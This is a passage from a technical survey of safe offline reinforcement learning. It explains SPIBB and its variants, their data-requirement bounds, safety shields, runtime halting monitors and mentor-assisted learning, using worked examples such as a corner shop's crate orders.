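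The step takes one pass through the actions, so SPIBB runs about as fast as ordinary planning. Petrik and colleagues proposed maximising the worst-case improvement over the baseline, but that problem is NP-hard. SPIBB is faster, but it may miss a better policy that would also have been safe.

If every action in a state is in B, the new policy follows the baseline there. For example, if nine crates are left and the data include no such evening, SPIBB orders what the owner would have ordered. A planner with a halt state had no good way to rank the 11 possible orders in that case.

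SPIBB can only move probability between actions that the data cover well. If the owner has always ordered five crates, every other order has a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero, so SPIBB returns the old policy unchanged. When the baseline produced the data, SPIBB can improve on it only if the baseline varied its actions.

### The guarantee

Let π̂ be the policy that SPIBB returns, and let V_max be a limit on the size of any policy's value, which is at most R_max/(1 − γ). With probability at least 1 − δ, π̂ is no more than ζ worse than the baseline π_b, where

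ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · ε − ( Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_b) )

ε = √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

(The main text of the 2019 paper prints the logarithm outside the square root. The paper's appendix puts it inside, as do Scholl and colleagues and Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*.)

ε is the largest error that the learned model should have at a pair with N∧ observations. It is almost the count-based bound of Petrik and colleagues, with an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, and it covers errors in the learned rewards as well as in the transition probabilities. The factor 4V_max/(1 − γ) converts this error into a loss of value.

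The learned model predicts a gain of Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_b). This can't be negative, because the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB chooses from. If the allowance for error is £300 and the predicted gain is £200, the new policy may be up to £100 worse than the baseline. If the predicted gain is £400, ζ is −£100, which certifies that the new policy is at least £100 better. The user learns the predicted gain only after planning, so a ζ set beforehand has to leave it out.

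### A threshold that the user chooses

Petrik and colleagues' bound for planning without safeguards is useless if even one pair has hardly any data, and Laroche and colleagues note that it would have been trivial in all their experiments. A useful guarantee requires enough observations of every pair, including orders that nobody would want to place. Wienhöft and colleagues point out that the older guarantee needs the threshold count for every pair, whereas SPIBB applies the threshold only to the pairs where it changes the policy.

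N∧ is therefore a parameter that the user chooses. At N∧ = 0, the set B is empty and SPIBB becomes planning without safeguards. If N∧ is higher than every count, SPIBB returns the baseline. In between, a higher threshold reduces ε but leaves fewer pairs to improve. A user can also calculate N∧ from the desired ζ and δ, as *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes, but the result is usually far too large to use, so most people tune N∧ instead.

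For a comparison with the baseline, this form of guarantee has an advantage over penalties and halting. Their theorems make a deduction for uncertain actions taken by the comparison policy, which here is the baseline. Suppose the shop's baseline takes an unknown pair on 1% of evenings. With γ = 0.95, MOReL's theorem then allows the new policy to fall short of the baseline by 6.7 · R_max, or about £1,700 when the routine is worth £2,000, in addition to the allowance for errors at known pairs. SPIBB's bound has no term for the baseline's unknown pairs, but its allowance for known pairs is about twice MOReL's at the same accuracy, so SPIBB gives the tighter guarantee only if the model is accurate at those pairs.

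### The proof in four steps

The proof has to show that the learned model predicts the values of both π̂ and π_b well, even though the model may be badly wrong at pairs in B.

1. **Regroup the steps.** Every policy that copies the baseline on B behaves in the same way whenever it takes a rarely seen action. The planner has a free choice only on the remaining occasions. The proof treats everything from one free choice to the next as a single long action: take a well-observed action a, then follow the baseline's rarely seen actions until the next free choice comes up. Reinforcement learning has a name for such a long action, an option, and for an MDP built from them, a semi-MDP. Each policy that SPIBB may choose corresponds to a policy in this semi-MDP, and the reverse also holds.

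2. **Count the long actions.** If the baseline produced the data, each record of a well-observed action also shows what the baseline did next. At least N∧ observations of the action therefore give N∧ observations of the whole long action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all long actions are accurate at once. The error in where they end, after discounting, is at most ε, and the error in their reward is at most ε times the largest reward a long action can bring.

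3. **Add up the errors.** Run the same policy in the true semi-MDP and in the estimated one. At each free choice, the error in where the long action ends costs at most εV_max. The error in its reward also costs at most εV_max, because a long action can last many steps and collect up to V_max. With discounting, the total is at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ), so |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| is no larger than that for any permitted π.

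4. **Compare the two policies.** The model may overrate π̂ by 2εV_max/(1 − γ) and underrate π_b by the same amount. The true gain is therefore at least the predicted gain minus 4εV_max/(1 − γ), which is the theorem.

Laroche and colleagues suspect that the bound in step 3 is twice as large as it needs to be, but have not proved a tighter one. Halving it would halve the allowance for error, and the same guarantee would need only a quarter of the observations.

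### Can a bad estimate spread?

SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for a rarely seen action, but it still uses the model's uncorrected estimate of what that action leads to when it evaluates the state. If that estimate is badly wrong, the state's value could be far too high, and a well-observed action in an earlier state could look good merely because it tends to lead there.

Suppose again that the street party leads the model to predict £250 from ordering ten crates when four are left, while the true average is £60. If the owner has spent 100 evenings with four crates left and ordered ten on one of them, the baseline probability of that order is about 1%. The error of £190 then raises the estimated value of having four crates left by only £1.90.

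This works because the ledger records what happened when the owner followed their usual habits. Chance aside, a state-action pair is rare in the ledger only if the shop seldom reaches that state or the owner seldom takes that action there. Either way, the pair has little effect on what usually follows a well-observed action.

Now suppose the ledger came from another shopkeeper, who ordered ten crates only once when four were left. The baseline orders ten on 90% of such evenings. SPIBB copies the 90%, so the same error now inflates the value of having four crates left by £171. The planner may then change the previous evening's order to one that tends to leave four crates, even if it knows the effects of that order well. Step 2 of the proof fails because the records no longer show what the baseline does after a well-observed action. Laroche and colleagues state the requirement that the data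 come from the baseline in a footnote to the proof. SPIBB also did well in their tests on randomly collected data, but the theorem does not apply to those tests.

Even with the right data, the program computes its estimates differently from the published proof, which does not address the difference. Step 2 estimates each long action directly from the recorded runs. The program instead multiplies one-step estimates by the baseline's exact probabilities, and it has no estimate for an action that never occurred. Suppose the baseline chooses evenly among 1,000 actions in some state, and the data cover 100 visits. At least 900 of the actions are missing from the data, so the model has no estimates for at least 90% of the baseline's choices there. A program that fills in zeros for the missing estimates may badly underrate the state, and then avoid well-observed actions that lead to it.

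Replacing each action's exact probability with its recorded frequency closes the gap in this example, because actions missing from the data then have a probability of zero. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* estimates the baseline this way, following earlier work by Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes. This also helps when nobody has written the baseline down. But in a state with no recorded visits, the estimate defaults to equal probabilities for all actions, so the shop would order a random number of crates on that first nine-crate evening.

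### Lowering a rare action but never raising it

In the four-action example, SPIBB keeps taking action 1 even though that action has the lowest estimated value. Laroche and colleagues call this original version Π_b-SPIBB. They also tried a looser rule, Π≤b-SPIBB, which lets the new policy take a rarely seen action less often than the baseline does, but never more often.

The program goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. It gives each rarely seen action its baseline probability, or whatever probability is left if that is less. When it reaches a well-observed action, it gives that action all the remaining probability and stops. In the example, action 4 comes first and gets 0.2, and action 3 gets the other 0.8. Actions 1 and 2 get nothing, and the state's predicted value rises to 3.2.

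The proof no longer works because the permitted policies can now differ in how often they take rarely seen actions. The planner is now also free to choose whether to keep such an action, based on a few observations, and it can drop one that happened to turn out badly in the data.

Suppose a cleaning robot is stuck under a sofa. On each step the baseline waits with probability 99% and reverses hard with probability 1%. Reversing gives a reward of −0.1 and frees the robot half the time, after which it earns 1 a step for ever. With γ = 0.99, the baseline's value is about 33 when the robot is stuck and 100 when it is free. If the data contain two attempts to reverse, there is a one-in-four chance that both failed. In that case reversing appears only to lose reward, so Π≤b-SPIBB never reverses and the robot stays stuck for ever, with a value of zero. Π_b-SPIBB still reverses 1% of the time, so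 its value remains about 33.

Actions that a competent baseline rarely takes are usually poor ones, so dropping them tends to help. That may be why the variant was even safer than the original in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. They think there may be an exception when the owner collects new data with each policy and plans again, because a policy that never takes an action produces no new data about it.

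Both versions allow either any change to the baseline's probability for a state-action pair or none, except that the variant also allows reductions at uncertain pairs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead allows small changes at uncertain pairs, but Scholl and colleagues later showed that an assumption behind its safety claim does not hold in general.

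### SPIBB with a neural network

For continuous states, where counting fails, Laroche and colleagues adapted DQN (deep Q-network), a method that trains a neural network to predict action values directly from recorded transitions. For each record of a reward r and a next state s′, the network learns to match a target y. In ordinary DQN, y is r plus γ times the highest estimated value of any action in s′. In SPIBB-DQN it is

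y = r + γ · Σ_{a′ in B} π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + γ · ( Σ_{a′ not in B} π_b(a′ | s′) ) · max_{a′ not in B} Q(s′, a′)

The sum over B covers the rarely seen actions, weighted by how often the baseline takes them. The rest of the probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. If s′ is the state in the four-action example, the target is r + 3γ, while ordinary DQN would use r + 4γ. Overestimates of rarely seen actions still enter the target, but the maximum excludes these actions, so their weights cannot exceed the baseline's probabilities.

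Laroche and colleagues prove that, for finite MDPs, exactly one set of action values satisfies these equations, and that SPIBB finds the same values with a learned model. A neural network only approximates this solution and also needs a substitute for the counts that define B.

The substitute is a pseudo-count, in which similar records count as fractions. Each recorded state-action pair is compared with the pair being counted. If the actions are the same and the distance d between the states is at most 1, the record adds 1 − d. Otherwise it adds nothing. For example, three records of the same action at distances of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 add 0.8, 0.3 and 0, for a pseudo-count of 1.1.

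The pseudo-count rule assumes that an action has similar effects in nearby states. This is reasonable for the simulated helicopter in Laroche and colleagues' test, though they call the rule a heuristic. The pseudo-count also depends on the units of measurement. If a change of units doubles the distances, the pseudo-count in the example falls from 1.1 to 0.6. A pseudo-count of N∧ therefore doesn't guarantee the error bound ε that N∧ real observations of the same state-action pair would, and the theorem does not cover SPIBB-DQN.

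Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, note that existing guarantees for safe policy improvement mostly cover offline problems small enough to represent in a table. They prove similar guarantees for learned representations of the state, but in the online setting, where the program can keep collecting data.

### When the baseline makes rare mistakes

SPIBB corrects the baseline's frequent mistakes more readily than its rare ones. Suppose the controller of a chemical plant opens the wrong valve once in every 1,000 visits to a common state. In data covering 4,000 visits, it opened that valve four times and ruined the batch each time. With N∧ = 10, four cases are too few, so opening the valve is in the bootstrapped set and the new policy keeps doing it once in every 1,000 visits. If the controller had made the mistake ten times as often, the data would contain about 40 cases and SPIBB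 would remove the mistake.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the new policy will not be much worse than the old one. Π≤b-SPIBB would drop the valve action here because the action's estimated value is so low, but it can drop the robot's only means of escape for the same reason.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* stresses that SPIBB relies on a safe baseline and puts no lower bound on the safety of the result. It therefore adds a shield, a rule that bans actions in advance. The user must say which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible at all. The program then works in three steps:

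1. From the counts, calculate an interval for each transition probability, so that all the intervals contain the true values with high probability.
2. For each state-action pair, find the best chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. Ban the action unless this chance exceeds 1 − θ, where the user chooses θ.
3. Share the baseline's probability for banned actions equally among the allowed ones, and run SPIBB with this corrected baseline. Banned actions join the bootstrapped set, where their probability is now zero.

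Unlike N∧, the shield can ban an action after four bad outcomes, or even without any. With so few observations the intervals are wide, so the calculation assigns a high probability to reaching an unsafe state whenever the action could lead to one. SPIBB's improvement guarantee is now relative to the corrected baseline.

The shield's guarantee does not depend on how good the baseline is, but it holds only with high probability and is weaker than it may sound. An action passes if the system could still reach a target safely by acting as cautiously as possible afterwards, but the new policy need not be that cautious. The check also does not account for risks already taken. With θ = 0.2, an action that has a 5% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves a safe route open will pass every time, and a policy that takes it 20 times has only a 36% chance of avoiding disaster. If no action in a state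 passes, the program allows those that come closest to the threshold, without the guarantee.

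## How much data the baseline guarantee needs

SPIBB lets a planner change the baseline's probability for a state-action pair only if the pair has at least N∧ observations. Solving the theorem for N∧, without the predicted gain, gives

N∧ = ( 32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

A small problem might have 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and every policy's value between −1 and 1. Suppose the user wants 95% confidence that the new policy is at most 0.1 worse than the baseline. The fraction is then 1,280,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so each state-action pair needs about 32.8 million observations before the planner may depart from the baseline there. At one observation per evening, the corner shop would need nearly 90,000 years to collect them for a single pair.

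Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the threshold only to 37.8 million observations per pair. Each extra state adds about 890,000, and halving the permitted loss multiplies the threshold by four. A longer horizon raises it far more, to 820 million at 95% confidence with γ = 0.99 and the same range of values.

Researchers use much lower thresholds than the theorem requires. Scholl and colleagues chose N∧ = 10 for SPIBB on one benchmark and 7 on another because those values performed best. In the 25-state problem, the theorem permits a loss of 181 at a threshold of 10, although no two policies there can differ by more than 2. The permitted loss falls to 2 only at a threshold of about 82,000 observations. SPIBB may still work well with a threshold of 10, but the theorem cannot explain why.

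### Smaller changes where data are scarcer

With N∧ = 10, SPIBB treats a pair seen nine times like one never seen, and a pair seen ten times like one seen a million times. Soft-SPIBB, the method of Nadjahi and colleagues, replaces this cut-off with a budget. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the count, and the user chooses the budget ε.

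Suppose that, at some stock level, the shop's error bounds are 0.2 for ordering four crates, 0.3 for ordering five and 1.3 for ordering ten. Moving a share m of the probability from four crates to five uses 0.5m of the budget, because the probabilities of both actions change. With ε = 0.15, the planner can move up to 30 percentage points. Moving probability from four crates to ten uses 1.5m, so the planner can move at most 10 points.

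Nadjahi and colleagues offered a proof that this was safe. Because errors can build up over a sequence of steps, the proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly. If the system takes action a in state s and then follows the baseline, the average error bound at the next state-action pair must be at most κ times e(s, a), the bound at the current pair, for some constant κ below 1/γ. The resulting guarantee contains the factor 1/(1 − κγ), the sum of the series 1 + κγ + (κγ)² + …, which converges only if κγ is below 1.

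Scholl and colleagues showed that a simple problem breaks this assumption. A starting state has one action, which leads to either of two final states with equal probability. If the data contain 200 visits to the starting state, 100 of which led to each final state, then each final state has half as many observations as the start, and its error bound is √2, or about 1.41, times as large. At γ = 0.95, the proof allows a factor of at most 1.05. With an uneven split of 150 visits to one final state and 50 to the other, the average error bound rises to 1.58 times the bound at the start.

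Two successors are enough to break the assumption when γ is above 1/√2 (about 0.71), and smaller discount factors require more successors. The assumption fails because the final states can be reached only from the start. If other routes also led to them, they might have plenty of data.

Scholl and colleagues also searched randomly generated problems with 50 states for cases where the assumption held. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied it at every pair. This leaves Soft-SPIBB without a proof, but it does not show that its policies are bad.

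### Repairing the proof

The repaired algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds a second condition, from which the "Adv" (for "advantageous") comes. For each recorded visit to a pair, the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed. The average of these sums, Q̂(s, a), estimates the value of taking action a and following the baseline afterwards. In every state, the new policy must do at least as well as the baseline according to these estimates:

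Σ_a Q̂(s, a) π(a | s) ≥ Σ_a Q̂(s, a) π_b(a | s)

Let G_max be the largest size of the discounted total in any single run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is then at most

ζ = ε · G_max / (1 − γ)

worse than the baseline. The proof starts from an exact identity. The difference between the two policies' values is a discounted sum, over the states that the new policy visits, of

Σ_a Q(s, a) · ( π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) )

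where Q is the true value of taking an action and then following the baseline. Replacing Q with Q̂ changes each term by at most εG_max, because of the budget. The terms with Q̂ cannot be negative, because of the second condition. Adding up εG_max over the discounted steps gives ζ.

This avoids the assumption about growing uncertainty, since every value in the calculation is the baseline's own and comes directly from recorded rewards. It also avoids the 2^|S| in SPIBB's theorem. The program estimates one number for each pair instead of a whole distribution over next states, so the error bound is only

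e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( 2 |S| |A| / δ ) )

In the 25-state problem, if G_max is also 1, a permitted loss of 0.1 gives a budget of 0.005. Moving all of the probability from one action to another then requires about 2.65 million observations of each action, a twelfth of what SPIBB needs. Moving a tenth of the probability requires about 26,500. The soft rule can therefore make small changes with far less data than SPIBB's theorem requires for any change.

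The theorem requires the recorded returns for each pair to be independent. Returns from separate episodes can meet this requirement if the program uses only one visit from each episode. In one long recording, two visits a few steps apart share most of their later rewards, so a thousand visits may contain much less information than a thousand independent returns.

### Tests on the waterfall

Scholl and colleagues then set the methods' constants so that the guarantees were meaningful. They used the simulated boat that has to stay near a waterfall, a problem with 25 states and five actions. The baseline's value was 29.5, and the best possible policy's was about 43. They allowed a loss of 8.

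Scholl and colleagues calculated a threshold of 1,832,114 observations for SPIBB. That figure matches the formula with δ = 0.95, but the stated value is δ = 0.05, which gives about 2.07 million. With either threshold, SPIBB would have returned the baseline unless the data contained far more than 10 million steps, so Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out.

They tested Adv-Soft-SPIBB with the error bound above, which uses only counts, and with one based on an inequality by Maurer and Pontil. The second bound also uses the variance of the recorded returns and can be much tighter when that variance is low. They also tested DUIPI, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value. The table gives the 1%-CVaR, the average performance over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

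| Recorded steps | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, counts only | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, with variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The user of Adv-Soft-SPIBB fixes the permitted loss in advance, so its guaranteed minimum was 21.5 throughout. Its worst runs stayed well above that. No guarantee failed in any run, although the settings allowed failures in 1% of runs, which suggests that the bounds are looser than necessary.

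Only DUIPI certified a clear improvement, with a lower bound 7.7 above the baseline's value from 500,000 recorded steps. This is a weaker kind of certificate because the bound depends on DUIPI's approximate variance. The problem is also tiny and the recordings cover it very thoroughly, with an average of 4,000 observations for each of the 125 state-action pairs.

Tightening the guarantee slowed learning. When Scholl and colleagues reduced the permitted loss for Adv-Soft-SPIBB from 8 to 4, the worst-case average after a million steps fell from 32.1 to 30.9 with the simpler bound, and from 35.4 to 33.2 with the variance-based one. Reducing δ to 0.001 instead lowered this average by at most 0.5.

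### Turning each transition into two-way branches

Most of SPIBB's data requirement in larger problems comes from the term 2^|S|. The theorem has to bound the error in a whole distribution over next states, and the standard way to do so considers all 2^|S| subsets of those states. The logarithm of this term is proportional to |S|, so the threshold grows almost linearly with the number of states.

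Wienhöft and colleagues reduce this term by rewriting each transition as a chain of two-way branches. Suppose an order leaves no crates with probability 0.5, one crate with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.2. The first branch separates "none" from "some", with probability 0.5 each. If some are left, the second separates "one" from "two", with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The chance of one crate is still 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

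The points between branches become artificial states with no choice of action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. Each branch has only two outcomes, and 2^|S| becomes 2². The rewriting creates more states, up to |S|²|A| in total, but their number enters the formula only through the logarithm:

N∧ = ( 32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 8 |S|² |A|² / δ )

The rewriting is needed only for the proof. SPIBB itself runs as before, with a lower threshold.

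A second formula tightens the error bound for each branch. It treats the branch as a coin of unknown bias and uses the beta distribution to find an interval that contains the bias with high probability. This assumes that every bias is equally likely before any data arrive. The table shows the results of all three formulas for problems with four actions and otherwise the same settings as the 25-state example.

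| States | SPIBB | Two-way branches | Two-way branches, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million | 13 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million | 22 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues report that two-way branches reduce the data requirement tenfold at around 100 states and δ = 0.1, but their formulas give a factor of about five. They acknowledge that more than 10 million observations per pair is still infeasible.

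The published proof also appears to have a gap. It bounds the error at the first branch of each chain, but not at the later branches, which the program must estimate from fewer observations. In the example, only half the recorded evenings reach the second branch. The proof therefore does not seem to establish logarithmic growth, though such growth may well be achievable.

Wienhöft and colleagues started their experiments with a hand-picked threshold for SPIBB and calculated the loss it permits. They then found the lower thresholds that permit the same loss under the new formulas. In a 25-state grid, SPIBB with the lowest threshold started improving on the baseline with about half as much data. A user could have picked that threshold without the formulas, but they provide a reason to think it is no less safe than the original. However, the loss permitted at these thresholds was too large for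 the guarantee to be useful in practice.

### Estimating the baseline and pooling observations

When the baseline's action probabilities are unknown, SPIBB can use the recorded action frequencies instead, as Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) proposed. This can eliminate rare actions. An action that the baseline takes 1% of the time in a state has a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 visits to that state, in which case SPIBB gives it a probability of zero. If that action was the only way out of a bad situation, as it was for the cleaning robot under the sofa, the new policy can never escape.

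*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* reduces the amount of data needed by assuming more about the problem. The user must know which state-action pairs share unknown probabilities, and the program pools the observations from those pairs. In the shop, the next evening's stock may depend only on the total of the crates left and the crates ordered. Four left and five ordered would have the same effect as five left and four ordered. There are 110 pairs but only 20 possible totals, so each total would have more data than most single pairs.

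SPIBB's proof still holds after pooling if the pooled cases have the same probabilities. If customers avoid yesterday's milk, the probabilities differ between the two cases. The pooled count would still look large enough, so the planner would rely on an estimate that was wrong for both.

The paper also introduces a way to remove bad actions without any data. For each state, the program calculates the total reward the best policy would earn if every uncertain outcome went as badly as possible. It then calculates the total each action would earn if every outcome went as well as possible. If an action's best-case total is below the state's worst-case total, no optimal policy takes that action, and the program deletes it. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can guarantee a total of 0, while one action earns about −182 at best. This test could remove some of the rare mistakes that SPIBB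 copies from the baseline, because it does not depend on how often an action occurred. But it requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible.

The researchers tested both ideas on five simulated problems, with 1,024 runs for each dataset size. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Deleting actions gave about the same reduction in the two problems where it found any to delete. A more exact deletion method, which passes the equations to a general-purpose logic solver, was too slow. One solver took six hours to establish that a single pair in the grid could not be deleted, and another gave no answer in twelve hours.

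Pooling made the worst runs worse in some problems, because one bad estimate then affects many pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the effect. The paper notes that every loss stayed within the permitted amount, but this is weak reassurance. Rock-paper-scissors scores range from −20 for losing all 20 rounds to 20 for winning them all, so no policy can be more than 40 worse than another. At a threshold of 200, the permitted loss was 41. At 1,000, it was 19, nearly half the range.

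All of these methods keep a table of states. Deep SPI avoids the table, but it needs new data from the real system, which an offline planner cannot collect.

### What a shield can certify with less data

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, adds a guarantee that may need far fewer observations. Its shield bans actions that might lead to an unsafe state, and so has to bound the probability of a disaster instead of a small difference in long-run value. For each possible transition, the program takes the estimated probability and allows an error of

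η = √( ln(2 / δ_T) / (2 N(s, a)) )

in either direction, where δ_T is the total permitted chance of error divided by the number of possible transitions.

One of the paper's test problems has 50 states and four actions, each with four possible outcomes, or about 800 transitions. If the total error probability is set at 0.1, η is above 1 for an action seen four times, so the data rule out nothing. η falls to 0.22 at 100 observations and to 0.1 at 484. Suppose an action has an estimated 5% chance of leading into a trap and is otherwise safe. If the user tolerates a 20% risk, the shield bans the action at 100 observations, because the true risk could be 27%, but allows it at 484, because the risk is then at most 15%. When the danger is several steps ahead, the errors at each step add up, so the shield needs more data.

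The experiments compared SPIBB and DUIPI with and without a shield on four problems, with 1,000 runs for each dataset size. The shielded versions generally did better with small datasets, and the difference mostly disappeared as the data grew. The largest problem was a simplified Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding two ghosts. In this maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

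Shielded policies trained on little data were sometimes too cautious to complete the task. In a grid where the agent has to cross a frozen lake, they avoided the holes but never reached the goal. More data could also make the shielded baseline worse, because as the error intervals narrowed, more actions fell within the fixed risk limit, including some risky ones that the shield had previously banned.

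These experiments used count thresholds of 3 and 7. With the settings from the 25-state example, SPIBB's original formula would require about 105 billion observations of each state-action pair in the Pacman maze, so the improvement theorem does not explain the good results there. The shield's guarantee does not depend on the count threshold and can still hold in the maze if its conditions are met.

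## Refusing to act or asking for help during operation

A shield bans actions before deployment, using a list of unsafe states. A robot or car may reach states that no list covers, and the system must then decide during operation whether to continue.

### Halting in the model and halting in the world

The halt state of Kidambi and colleagues discourages plans that lead to unknown state-action pairs, but it has no effect once the real system has reached one. The planned policy has an action for every real state, including states where every action is unknown, so a deployed system that reaches such a state takes that action and continues. SPIBB's fallback to the baseline is part of the policy itself, so it still applies after deployment.

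Engineers could add a monitor that runs the detector at every step and switches the system off before it takes an unknown pair. If being off earns a known amount per step, the planner can give HALT that reward instead of the worst possible one. HALT then matches what really happens, and only the model's errors, the terms A and B, make a monitored policy's predicted value differ from its true value. With γ = 0.99, the earlier plan that earns 1 a step for 200 steps and then reaches an unknown pair scored 73 when HALT was worth −100. If being off earns nothing, the plan scores 87, which is accurate to within A + B.

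However, the planner has to assign the right value to being shut down. If a shutdown leaves a customer's delivery unfinished but the planner values it at zero, the planner will choose plans that end in a shutdown whenever the estimated value of the remaining work is even slightly negative.

### What a safe refusal needs

Stopping in the real world protects the user only under three conditions:

- The detector runs live and labels a pair unknown before the system takes it.
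- Some way of refusing is available in every state the system can reach.
- The loss from refusing has a known limit.

A warehouse robot parked at its charging point meets all three conditions. It has unlimited time to check its next move, it can stay where it is, and staying leaves it in the same state, so it can refuse again at the next step. If each step of work is worth £1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, refusing for ever costs £100 in discounted value.

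A car doing 30 metres per second on a motorway cannot refuse to act by leaving the controls alone, because it keeps moving and leaves its lane at the next bend. Braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared takes five seconds and 75 metres, and the driver behind may not react in time. Once stopped, the car is in a live lane, where staying put is also dangerous. Stopping is therefore an action whose outcome has to be predicted, like any other. If the recordings contain no emergency stops, stopping is itself an unknown state-action pair.

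Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but only if there is one and the detector gives enough warning. The car needs a known route to a safe stop from every state it may pass through. A monitor added after planning can't guarantee such a route, because whether one exists depends on the roads and speeds the planner chose. A robot that is safe when parked also loses that advantage once it is halfway up a ramp with a load.

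Asking a person for help doesn't remove these conditions. A vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels 300 metres while it waits ten seconds for a reply.

### Asking a mentor when the state is unfamiliar

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) begins with an agent choosing between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from anything it observes. Since a wrong choice can't be undone, no learner can guarantee high reward without further assumptions.

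Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. A run lasts T steps with no resets, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. States are points in an n-dimensional space, and exactly the same state may never occur twice. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and run separately, so the mentor takes the place of the baseline.

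Running the agent and the mentor separately matters because some definitions of regret compare the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reached. Under those definitions, an agent that has ruined itself looks faultless, since no action can help it any more. Under the definition of Plaut and colleagues, an agent that picks the bad action where the mentor would have picked the good one has a regret of up to T − 1.

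At each step, the agent does the following:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored requests for help for states where the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is within a distance ε of the current state, the agent takes the proposed action.
3. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer, and stores the state together with the action.

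The ordinary algorithm also asks questions at random moments to work out which policy the mentor is following. The test in step 2 applies to state-action pairs. If a state is close to several where the mentor braked but far from any where the mentor accelerated, the agent may brake there without help but may not accelerate.

The distance threshold is

ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

and the theorem gives these bounds, where O(·) leaves out constant factors:

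regret = O( L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ) )

questions = O( T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]) )

L limits how fast the mentor's advice loses its value with distance, d measures the complexity of the class of policies the mentor might be following, and D is the diameter of the region the agent visits. σ measures how widely the next state is spread. With a stricter measure of complexity, the term 1/σ drops out and an adversary may choose the states. Because the exponent is below 1, regret per step and questions per step both fall towards zero as the run gets longer, if the other quantities stay fixed.

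The proof balances the risk of disaster against the number of states the agent must store. Suppose the agent takes a proposed action that differs from the mentor's. The mentor took the proposed action in a state at most ε away, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the chance of disaster. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the ordinary algorithm makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) such mistakes, which together add about L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) to the risk over the whole run. In a disaster the agent can lose at most the reward of all T steps, which gives the bound on regret. A smaller ε would be safer, but the agent would then need about (1/ε)ⁿ stored states to cover the space.

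That last figure makes the result hard to apply in practice. In the table, T is a million steps in the middle columns, and every constant is 1.

| Dimensions, n | Distance threshold | Share of steps with a question | Run length at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 5 | 0.1 | 32% | 10²⁴ steps |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

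Even a robot arm with five joints has a ten-dimensional state, with an angle and a speed for each joint. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recordings made beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions, but their theorem assumes no prior data.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. An action that the mentor takes in one state must be nearly as good in similar states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that measures distance by size alone will wrongly treat the two spots as alike. The agent must also compute distances exactly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which is still a major open problem. The state must be fully observable, and the class of policies must include the mentor's, just as KWIK requires the true hypothesis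 to be in its class. They conclude that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

Finally, the mentor must always be available and must answer before the agent acts. This is possible in the shop, where the owner has all evening to settle an order, and in surgery, where a supervising surgeon can take over when the machine pauses. A car on the motorway can't wait for help unless a driver is already watching the road.

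The theorem guarantees only that the agent's performance approaches the mentor's, so the agent may inherit the mentor's bad habits. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy in which the agent can approach the best possible reward, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result also requires finitely many states and hypotheses.

### Committing or abstaining without a mentor

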